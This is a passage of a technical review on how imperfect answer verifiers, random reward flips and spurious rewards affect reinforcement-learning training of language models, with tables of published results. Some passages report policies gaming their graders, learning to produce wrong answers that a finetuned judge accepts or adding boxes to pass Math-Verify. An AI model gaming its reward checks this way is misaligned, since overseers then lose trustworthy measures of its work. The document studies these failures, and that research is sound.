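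Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much larger figure in *TinyV*. They had a smaller reasoning model answer each of about 250,000 problems four times, then collected the 226,000 boxed answers that Prime Verifier, another rule-based program, rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5 percent of these were correct. The researchers checked 200 of that group by hand and found that all but one were correct. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was natural language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

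The 38 percent is the share of *rejected* responses that were right, though the paper's abstract presents it as a share of model responses. The false-negative rate is the share of *right* responses that the program rejected. The program rejected 226,000 of about a million responses, so it accepted at most some 780,000. Counting those as right, along with the 87,000 wrongly rejected, gives a false-negative rate of around 10 percent, or somewhat more if many responses had no boxed answer. That is in line with the other measurements. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues (2025) found 10.4 percent false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based verifier on MATH-500.

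### Judges that see the reference answer

Cai and colleagues also tested a language model as the verifier on MATH-500. The model accepted 33.6 percent of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of the right ones. Its Youden's J is therefore 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.50, compared with 0.90 for the program.

The ranking reverses in *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Its benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with one response that people labelled right and one they labelled wrong. The judge sees the question, the reference answer and the response. Since half of the responses are right, guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, and J is twice the accuracy, minus one.

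| Verifier | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | Average accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 85.6 | 75.6 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 66.95 | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0 | 94.8 | 99.2 | 91.4 | 95.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.2 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 79.6 | 81.10 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8 | 63.6 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 60.95 | 0.22 |

Much of Math-Verify's low average comes from multiple-choice and text answers, which it wasn't designed to grade. But good judges also beat it on numbers and expressions, so the judge that did poorly in Cai and colleagues' test isn't typical of all judges. Larger judges are considerably more accurate, but a judge has to grade every rollout, and small ones take much less compute. Without the reference answer, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 95.8 to 78.9 percent, because it had to work out for itself whether the answer was right.

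The harder version of the benchmark contains 1,000 responses on which five strong judges split three to two. The best judges score 87.9 percent on these responses, Math-Verify 76.0 percent and GPT-4o 72.6 percent. A verifier that rejected every response would score 70.9 percent, because 709 of them are wrong. Yan and colleagues observe that the larger judges tended to accept wrong answers, which would explain why so many of the disputed responses are wrong.

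Developers can also train a small model specifically to verify answers. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark with the same name, tested several such models on about 4,000 expert-level questions in mathematics and the sciences. When the verifiers saw the full response and had to answer briefly, the trained verifier xVerify-3B was 81.3 percent accurate in mathematics, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was 78.2 percent accurate. But xVerify accepted only 57 percent of the right answers, while Qwen accepted 92 percent. Since their accuracies were so close, Qwen must also have accepted far more wrong answers. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, but it matters in RL because a policy can learn to produce whatever a judge wrongly accepts.

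### One rejected rollout in a group of eight

When the verifier in the biscuit problem rejected one of the two correct rollouts for writing 0.5, that rollout's advantage fell to −0.38, the same as for the six wrong ones, while the accepted rollout's rose to +2.65. The policy can still learn to multiply from such a group, because the steps that the two correct rollouts share get a combined advantage of +2.27, about a third less than the +3.46 they would have had if both had been accepted. The policy loses whatever is peculiar to the rejected rollout, such as writing the answer as a decimal. If the verifier always rejects decimals, the policy can learn to avoid them, and the error then becomes rarer by itself. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to add a box to their answers so that Math-Verify would accept them.

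A false negative does more harm in two other cases. If the checker rejects the only correct rollout, all eight rewards are zero and the group provides no learning signal. If all eight rollouts are correct and the checker rejects one, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, the largest magnitude possible in a group of this size, when correct grading would have given every rollout an advantage of zero. False negatives therefore slow learning on hard problems and add noise on easy ones.

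Xu and colleagues measured the effect on hard problems by regrading the rollouts of a GRPO run on 5,000 difficult questions. Prime Verifier marked every rollout wrong for 50 percent of the prompts, while the language models did so for 35 percent. The gap narrowed later in training. They also report that the cumulative share of questions with at least one false negative rose steadily to about half. A cumulative share cannot fall, so the rise doesn't show that the problem was getting worse.

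### What better verifiers gain in training

Xu and colleagues finetuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, TinyV, to verify answers by responding "True" or "False". It runs only when Prime Verifier rejects a response, and adds 6 percent to the computation. Using TinyV raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on four benchmarks from 51.8 to 54.5, and that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 57.2 to 60.0.

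Most of this gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues assembled from questions whose answers are hard to verify. Scores on it rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points. On the other three benchmarks they rose by an average of 0.2 and 1.6 points, and nearly all of the 1.6 comes from four more correct answers on AMC, a small set of competition problems. Prime Verifier was also known to make mistakes on the training questions, so TinyV had more errors to correct than it would have had on an ordinary dataset. However, Xu and colleagues graded the other three benchmarks with Prime Verifier, which may have favoured the model trained on its verdicts.

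Huang and colleagues tested the same design, which they call a hybrid verifier, with several judges used after Math-Verify. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on three datasets. The two mathematics columns give the average score on six benchmarks, and the last column gives the score on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Verifier used in training | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
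|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| With an off-the-shelf 1.5B judge | 57.3 | – | – |
| With general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| With their own finetuned 1.5B judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The off-the-shelf judge added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7 percent. Training longer with Math-Verify alone did not reach the same score. The science results suggest that RL can help even when the verifier is often wrong. Math-Verify rejected more than half of the correct answers there, but training with it still improved the model by 5 points. Repairing the verifier added another 3.6 points, which is only seven questions on a 198-question test.

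The judges' offline accuracy predicted these results poorly. Of the correct responses that Math-Verify had rejected, the off-the-shelf judge accepted 49 percent, Huang and colleagues' finetuned judge accepted 62 percent, and general-verifier, a judge trained by other researchers, accepted 86 percent. The last two were also more precise than the off-the-shelf judge. Yet training a policy with general-verifier worked no better than training it with the off-the-shelf judge, and using the finetuned judge worked worse because the policy learned to produce wrong responses that this judge accepted.

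xVerify is another example. It is far more accurate than Math-Verify as a classifier but gained only 0.8 points over it as a reward, according to Gupta and Joshi. In Huang and colleagues' hybrid design, the 3-billion-parameter version did better. The policy reached 21.7 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 15.3 for Math-Verify alone and 20.4 with the off-the-shelf judge. That is a single benchmark of 30 problems, but the policy also showed no sign of fooling xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning.

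Large differences in judge accuracy do affect training. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several judges, each as the sole verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, judges that scored 92 percent or more on Yan and colleagues' benchmark improved the policy, while those that scored 81 percent or less left it worse than before RL. A judge at 81 percent has a J of about 0.62 on that benchmark, so it still separates right answers from wrong ones far better than chance. The overall error rate evidently doesn't determine whether training will help.

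### Testing a verifier before training

Some errors are easy to find in advance. Ray started with a deliberately crude verifier that took the first number in a response as the answer, and it accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28. Checking for contradictory final answers didn't reduce it further, but parsing numbers more strictly reduced it to zero. Ray had written the wrong responses to trigger known bugs, so the final verifier may still have other bugs.

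A stricter verifier can also fail to read more responses. In Ray's other test, a verifier based on SymPy accepted none of the 60 wrong responses, while Math-Verify accepted 10, but it failed to read 24 of the 100 responses, compared with 10 for Math-Verify. None of the unreadable responses was correct, which would be unlikely with the more varied answers of a real dataset. Ray tried the verifiers only against simple search procedures and did not train a language model, so it is unknown how much such testing improves a real training run.

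A test set made before training also cannot cover everything the policy will write later, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.

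## Rewards flipped at random

Real verifiers err on particular kinds of answer, such as decimals or sets, so it is hard to separate the harm done by the number of errors from that done by their pattern. Several teams have therefore reversed some of a reliable verifier's verdicts at random. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the reward on 40 percent of training questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, still rose from about 5 percent to 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent without the reversals.

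They trained on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO, with four rollouts per question and no KL penalty. When a question's rewards were flipped, all its wrong rollouts received 1 and all its right ones received 0. With rewards flipped on up to 30 percent of questions, the model did about as well as with clean rewards. At 50 percent, training collapsed.

Lv and colleagues think that noisy rewards work because solutions with wrong answers still contain useful reasoning. In support, they report a peak of 70.2 percent from rewarding stock phrases such as "First I need to" without checking answers. But that result also makes the 72 percent weaker evidence that the model was learning from noisy verdicts. A simpler explanation, which assumes nothing about the reasoning in wrong solutions, is that at 40 percent flips the reward pushes the policy towards right answers on 60 questions in every hundred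 and away from them on 40, so the net push is still towards right answers.

### The average reward under random errors

Let $r^*$ be the reward that a response deserves, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\tilde r$ the reward that the verifier gives it. The verifier accepts wrong responses at the false-positive rate $f_+$ and rejects right ones at the false-negative rate $f_-$. A wrong response therefore earns $f_+$ on average and a right one earns $1-f_-$. A single formula covers both cases:

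$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = f_+ + (1-f_+-f_-)\,r^* = f_+ + J\,r^*$$

Here $J$ is Youden's J, the rate at which the verifier accepts right responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If a share $p$ of the rollouts in a group is right, the group's expected average reward is $f_+ + Jp$. Subtracting this average from the reward removes the constant $f_+$ and leaves $J(r^*-p)$, which is the clean advantage multiplied by $J$.

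For example, a verifier with a false positive rate of 10 percent and a false negative rate of 20 percent has a J of 0.7. Right rollouts get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. In the biscuit problem, where a quarter of the rollouts are right, the average reward is 0.275. If advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, a right rollout gets an average advantage of +0.525 and a wrong one −0.175, compared with +0.75 and −0.25 under a perfect verifier. The noise multiplies both advantages by 0.7, so the policy still moves in the same direction on average.

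El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) show in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that dividing by the standard deviation changes the factor. For large groups it becomes $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the clean and noisy rewards. On the biscuit problem the factor is 0.68, close to J. On a problem that the policy solves 95 percent of the time, it falls to 0.36, because the clean rewards barely vary and most of the variation in the noisy rewards comes from the verifier's errors. Random errors therefore weaken the signal most on problems that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

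### Positive, zero and negative J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a prediction about the course of training. If $w$ is the probability of a wrong answer to a question, then in the simplest version of their model GRPO changes it at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. Wrong answers die out if J is above 0 and take over if it is below 0. At 0 there is no systematic change. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J changes the rate of learning but not its "fate", and that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed.

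The prediction assumes that the verifier's errors are independent across responses and that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is right. It also assumes that the policy takes small steps on fresh rollouts, with groups large enough that sampling noise can be ignored. The policy must already solve the question occasionally, since otherwise there is no right answer to reinforce. Finally, the prediction assumes no KL penalty. When Rad and colleagues add one, accuracy settles between 0% and 100%, at a level that depends on J.

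Even under these assumptions, J alone doesn't determine the speed. With 10 percent false positives and 20 percent false negatives, the equation implies that cutting the error rate on a question from 10 to 1 percent takes about four times as long as with clean rewards. Dividing the clean-reward time by J would give only 1.4 times as long.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They chose at random, independently for each response, whether to flip its verdict. The table shows the percentage of 594 validation problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs of 1,410 steps each. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent.

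| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2 |

Learning moves in the predicted direction in every row. These runs don't test the claim about the final outcome, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests it more directly by training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with noisy rewards and increasing numbers of rollouts per question. The accuracy gap persisted despite much more compute. However, adding rollouts is not the same as adding training steps, so much longer training might still close the gap.

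Training with a J of zero can also go worse than the equation suggests. Rad and colleagues' model stayed near its starting point, but Lv and colleagues' training collapsed when 50 percent of rewards were flipped. The equation describes only the average change, and individual updates are still nonzero when the reward is uninformative. Without a KL penalty, nothing pulls the policy back if those updates accumulate.

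The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives harm training more than false negatives, which makes sense for a model that is usually wrong. With 70 percent false negatives, rewards are rare but every rewarded response is right, whereas with 70 percent false positives, only about 17 percent of rewarded responses are right if the model solves 12.8 percent of problems. The equation gives the same ordering because the many undeserved rewards increase $\tilde\sigma$. But it predicts the reverse once the model is nearly always right, since false negatives then cause most of the noise. False positives may therefore be more harmful mainly on hard problems.

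### Flips per question and per response

Lv and colleagues flipped rewards for whole questions because they expected that flipping them for individual responses would only make rewards sparser and slow convergence. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two and found that individual flips did more damage. They used GRPO on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each, where the reward is the share of tests passed. Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.900 with clean rewards, 0.891 when rewards were flipped for 10 percent of groups (all the responses to a question), and 0.864 when they were flipped for 10 percent of individual responses. GLM4 9B scored 0.905 with clean rewards, 0.900 with group flips and 0.866 with individual flips. Each model had only one or two runs with individual flips, but both showed the same pattern.

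The average reward is the same under both kinds of flip, so the formula with J can't explain the difference. With binary rewards, flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If a share $q$ of groups is flipped, the average advantage is exactly $(1-2q)$ times its value without flips, even after division by the standard deviation. Flipping individual responses changes which responses get higher rewards than others.

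The difference is clearest when all eight rollouts in a group are wrong. Flipping the whole group leaves their rewards equal, so the policy still learns nothing. Flipping a single response gives that wrong answer an advantage of +2.65. If each response has a 10 percent chance of a flip, 57 percent of these groups contain at least one. When all eight are right, a single flip gives a right answer an advantage of -2.65. Individual flips therefore add noise on problems where GRPO would otherwise make no update. Equal rewards don't protect the policy as fully in Lv and colleagues' experiment, because PPO doesn't use the group average.

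Plesner and colleagues also varied the share of flipped groups for Qwen3 8B. Late in training, the average score was within 1 point of the clean run at flip rates up to 20 percent, and 2 points below it at 30 percent. The evidence that training tolerates these flips is limited, because there were only 90 validation problems. At 20 percent flips, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40 percent, pass@1 fell from 0.814 to 0.756 while pass@16 matched the clean run, so the model was less reliable but could still find solutions.

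Errors in real verifiers also cluster by question. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between failures within groups of eight rollouts, although the difficulty of the question may account for part of it. But these clusters rarely reverse the rewards of a whole group. If a program rejects every right answer because the reference has an unusual format, the group has no effect on training. Plesner and colleagues make the more general point that two verifiers with identical error rates can preserve, reverse or erase the comparison within a group.

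### Where random errors cost more

With Llama-3.1-8B in place of Qwen, Lv and colleagues' method collapsed at 30 percent flips, as Gupta and Joshi report. J is 0.4 at that rate, so the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the failure to Llama's weaker reasoning, and note that it did poorly even with clean rewards. Llama's training may also be fragile. In Plesner and colleagues' coding experiment, Llama-3.1-8B fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505 by the end of training with clean rewards, and 10 percent group flips made little difference.

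El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses than Lv or Plesner and colleagues had found for Qwen models. They flipped the rewards of individual responses and trained with Dr. GRPO, the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows final accuracy at two noise levels, 10 percent false positives with 20 percent false negatives (J = 0.7) and 30 percent false positives with 40 percent false negatives (J = 0.3). The corrected columns show results with a method that rescales the rewards.

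| Model and test | Clean | J = 0.7 | J = 0.7, corrected | J = 0.3 | J = 0.3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.33 | 69.40 | 71.17 | 62.21 | 68.31 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.69 | 59.84 | 71.04 | 50.18 | 54.66 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.93 | 39.70 | 43.32 | 34.24 | 39.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.76 | 51.01 | 51.70 | 52.56 | 53.02 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.24 | 39.49 | 45.16 | 24.87 | 31.58 |

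Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B did equally well with clean rewards, but at a J of 0.3 the Llama model lost 0.2 points and the Qwen model lost 27.4. Evidently, strong reasoning doesn't guarantee tolerance of noise, and Llama models aren't always more vulnerable to it than others. Llama-3.2-1B had the largest loss, 30.7 points at a J of 0.1.

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that under a KL penalty, noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles, however long it runs. The simplest case is Dr. GRPO with an ideal policy that can adjust its answers to each question freely. The penalty then limits how far the odds of a right answer can rise:

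$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{J/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting success rate and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. From a 25 percent success rate and with $\beta = 0.5$, training settles at 71 percent with clean rewards and 57 percent with a J of 0.7. With $\beta = 0.01$, both end up at practically 100 percent. A lower ceiling can therefore explain large losses only if the penalty is strong.

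The training setup may also have lowered accuracy. The runs lasted a fixed number of epochs, so slower learning would show up as lower final accuracy. They also used no clipping, and Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points, so some of the accuracy loss comes from the setup.

### Correcting the gradient

If the error rates are known, a simple formula can remove their effect on the average reward. El Mansouri and colleagues adapt it from work on supervised learning with noisy labels:

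$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f_+}{1-f_+-f_-}$$

With 10 percent false positives and 20 percent false negatives, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. The average reward is then 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones.

In Dr. GRPO, however, the correction only divides by $J$, because subtracting the group average cancels $f_+$. This has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by $1/J$ and the weight of the KL penalty by $J$. It restores the size of the average update but enlarges the random variation by the same factor. The natural comparison would be an uncorrected run with those two settings retuned.

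The correction has no effect in standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation undoes any rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore estimate how much of the variance comes from errors, subtract it, and divide by the square root of the remainder.

They also tested the method on real judges, using two reward models that score responses without a reference answer. They turned each score into accept or reject. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20 percent of GSM8K's training questions and altered numbers in half of the correct solutions to create wrong ones. The correction raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.3 to 6.7 points with Dr. GRPO, and by 2.7 and 2.8 points with standard GRPO. On programming problems, with a third reward model, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

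One of their comparisons suggests that chance could account for much of this. They ran standard GRPO with the rescaled reward but without the variance adjustment, which by their derivation should be the same as no correction. With one reward model, accuracy dropped from 76.5 to 72.8. They take the drop as evidence that the adjustment is needed, but two equivalent methods should differ only by chance or because of implementation details. The 3.7-point drop is larger than most of the gains.

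Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The backward correction replaces the reward with an unbiased estimate of the true one, as in the formula above, and needs both error rates. It divides by J, so updates become erratic when J is small. With 40 percent false positives and 50 percent false negatives, an accepted response gets a reward of +6 and a rejected one gets −4.

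The forward correction reweights the terms of the policy gradient and needs only the false-negative rate, $f_-$. It gives accepted responses a weight of $f_-$ and rejected ones a weight of $f_- - 1$. Averaged over the verifier's errors, a right response then has a weight of 0 and a wrong one a weight of −J, so the policy moves away from wrong answers, and the false-positive rate affects only how fast. This suits rule-based verifiers, whose errors are mostly false negatives. A small language model can estimate the false-negative rate during training by rechecking the responses that the verifier rejected.

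Cai and colleagues report that both corrections beat uncorrected training across models and datasets, and that the forward correction converged faster and worked better under heavy noise. With the estimated false-negative rate, the forward correction also beat competing methods. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which Llama-3.2-3B, trained without a correction, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. If errors are independent, however, the uncorrected policy gradient already points in the right direction on average, so the gains from correction must come from the size and variability of the updates.

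### When errors are not independent

All of this analysis assumes that all correct responses are equally likely to be rejected and all wrong responses are equally likely to be accepted. But real errors often recur. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that the tests used to reward programs accept the same wrong programs every time, although in Zhang's experiment this hardly affected accuracy on held-out problems. A wrong answer key misgrades every rollout for a question in the same way, and corrections for random flips don't fix this.

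El Mansouri and colleagues' results with two reward models show that measured error rates can be a poor guide to which one will train the better policy. On the altered solutions, AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0 percent of the wrong ones and rejected 39.2 percent of the right ones, for a J of 0.59. The other reward model accepted 21.6 percent of the wrong ones and rejected 32.4 percent of the right ones, for a J of 0.46. Yet without correction, AceMath produced the weaker policy in all three comparisons, by 1.7 to 11.5 points. Its errors may have been more frequent on the policy's own responses, or followed a pattern that didn't show up on the altered solutions.

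A high J doesn't guarantee that training makes the policy more accurate. Suppose a verifier rejects 20 percent of right responses at random and accepts 10 percent of wrong ones, so that J is 0.7. If the false positives are also random, a right response earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. But suppose the verifier always accepts one kind of wrong response, which makes up a tenth of the wrong ones, and rejects all the others. J is still 0.7, but that kind earns 1, more than a right response does on average, so the policy that maximises the reward is always wrong. Neither correction would prevent this, because both use only the average error rates.

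## Qwen models that improved on random rewards

A reward decided by coin flip has a J of zero, so on average it should teach the policy nothing. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on such a reward, and the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 49.4 to 70.8 percent. Correct rewards raised it to 78.5 percent. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but most of the gain probably came from abilities the model already had but the test prompt failed to bring out.

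### Five rewards and ten models

Shao and colleagues trained models with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, and varied what earned a reward of 1. The table shows how much Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved after 300 steps.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | matching the reference answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | matching the most common of 64 answers sampled before training | +27.1 |
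| Wrong label | matching a majority answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip | +21.4 |
| Format | putting any answer in a box | +13.8 |

A score on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points, so even the smallest gain is much larger than the test's noise. Reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 also eventually produced gains of 15 to 20 points. A probability of zero changed nothing, as expected.

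The wrong-label run used only questions on which the majority answer was wrong. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these answers were close to the right one, so the reward still favoured mostly sound reasoning. A response can also match a label only if the verifier can extract its answer, so the reward partly works like the format reward. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports that at least 16 percent of the labels were actually right.

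The other nine models responded differently. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved more slowly on random rewards. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the random one. The two OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards and stayed roughly flat on random, format and wrong-label rewards. The four Llama models rarely gained from such rewards and sometimes lost accuracy. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods that need few or no reference answers, one using majority votes on the test questions and the other a single training example. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on the rest.

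### Solutions written as code

Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65 percent of its MATH-500 solutions. It had no way to run the code, so it predicted the output. The solutions with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for solutions in words alone. Training on random rewards gradually raised the share with code to as much as 95.6 percent. With correct rewards, the share rose and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

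Shao and colleagues also forced models to begin their answers with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4 to 64.4 percent, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 41.6 to 22.2 percent and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. Code therefore causes some of the improvement, and pushing models towards code would help only those that are good at it.

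Code can't explain the whole improvement. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-label reward helped as much as before on MATH-500. They suggest that training also brought out other useful behaviors, such as repeating less text.

### How clipping could favour likely responses

The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work. The February 2026 revision attributes the gains to clipping.

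With random rewards, a response's advantage averages zero whatever the response contains, so without clipping the expected gradient is also zero. Most of the rewarded responses may be right, but that alone doesn't explain why random rewards help, because advantages are relative and most of the penalised responses are then right too.

Clipping breaks this balance when GRPO makes several updates from one batch. Suppose the first updates have raised a token's probability by more than 20 percent. Clipping now blocks any further increase, so a positive advantage has no effect, while a negative one still pushes the probability down. If the probability has instead fallen by more than 20 percent, only a positive advantage has an effect. Averaged over random rewards, the gradient of the token's probability ratio $\rho$ is therefore multiplied by

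$$G(\rho)=\begin{cases}+\mu & \text{if } \rho<0.8\\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8\le\rho\le 1.2\\ -\mu & \text{if } \rho>1.2\end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is a positive number. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, show why this favours likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits at 0.68 and 1.02. It can never reach the upper limit, so the only systematic push it can get is upwards. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either, so the pushes roughly cancel.

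Clipping should thus make the policy's likely outputs even more likely, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B means more code. The example doesn't fully explain the shift to code, though, because only tokens with a probability above 0.83 cannot reach the upper limit, and the model used code 65 percent of the time. It may have been much more likely to use code on individual questions.

### Training without clipping

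Shao and colleagues tried three ways of removing clipping. In one they switched it off in the code, and in the other two they changed the batch sizes so that they used each batch for only one update. None of the three methods reliably improved the model over 650 steps, but results without clipping varied widely with the random seed, and some runs reached high accuracy.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that scores stayed flat on random rewards under RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the true policy gradient more closely than GRPO does. GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another. On a toy problem with two equally good actions, GRPO drifted towards the one that was more likely at the start, but the plain policy gradient did not. These results support the claim that GRPO is biased, but suggest that the bias doesn't reliably raise accuracy.

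Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that, in repeated runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens. Chen and colleagues calculate that the ordinary part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction, and conclude that clipping can't provide a useful signal.

That calculation compares only sizes. Under random rewards the ordinary part has no consistent direction, so its total effect grows roughly with the square root of the number of updates, while the effect of a consistent bias grows in proportion to the number of updates. A bias one seventeenth as large could therefore have an equal total effect after 17², or 289, updates. The training runs are better evidence than this calculation. Both teams saw some models improve without clipping, so clipping may contribute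 to the improvement but isn't necessary for it.

A related explanation is that random rewards help by making the output less varied. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training on random rewards with clipping makes output less varied across many model families. But in Chen and colleagues' runs without clipping, the output became more varied while accuracy rose.

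### A low starting score

The starting score of 49.4 percent depended heavily on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page about the project, reports that a prompt of irrelevant placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. That puts the model at about 69 percent before RL, within 2 points of its score after training on random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much lower with the official chat template, the fixed text that frames a conversation, than without it, and that much of the apparent gain from RL only recovered this loss.

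Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised the same objection to several RL papers, including this one, after comparing the papers' starting scores with official or standardised evaluations. The objection also applies to Lv and colleagues' experiment with flipped rewards, where Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 5 to 72.0 percent. Shao and colleagues measured 41.6 percent for the same model before training, so more than half of that rise may reflect a poor prompt or answer format in the starting measurement.

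A low starting score makes it less surprising that random rewards recovered the lost points, since even a small change in how the model begins its response can lead to a better solution. But the low score doesn't explain how random rewards produced the recovery.

### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen models improved on random rewards mainly because their training data included the test problems (contamination). They gave models the first 60 percent of each problem's text and counted how often the models reproduced the rest exactly.

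| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems with part of each question missing. This is strong evidence that it had seen many of them before.

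The gains from random rewards fit this pattern. The score rose by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, which Qwen had partly memorised. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But each AIME has only 30 problems, so chance may explain some of the difference.

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by generating arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have seen. They trained on 700 problems and tested on 300, using expressions of either 5 or 10 steps. The answers had many decimals, so the correct reward fell gradually as the error grew. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually scored higher than the best of 16 responses from the model before this training. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains with 5 steps, and these faded with 10.

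However, the new problems are long arithmetic calculations, which leave less choice of method than MATH-500 problems do. A reward that works by bringing out a better method would therefore also fail to improve scores on them. A more direct test would compare the gains on MATH-500 problems that Qwen can complete from memory with the gains on those it cannot. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces memorisation inside the network, but it treats questions that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, so it partly assumes that the gains come from memorisation.

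The contamination and clipping explanations are also compatible. Wu and colleagues themselves propose that clipping reinforced memorised answers, because a model assigns high probabilities to the tokens in those answers.

### Stronger models

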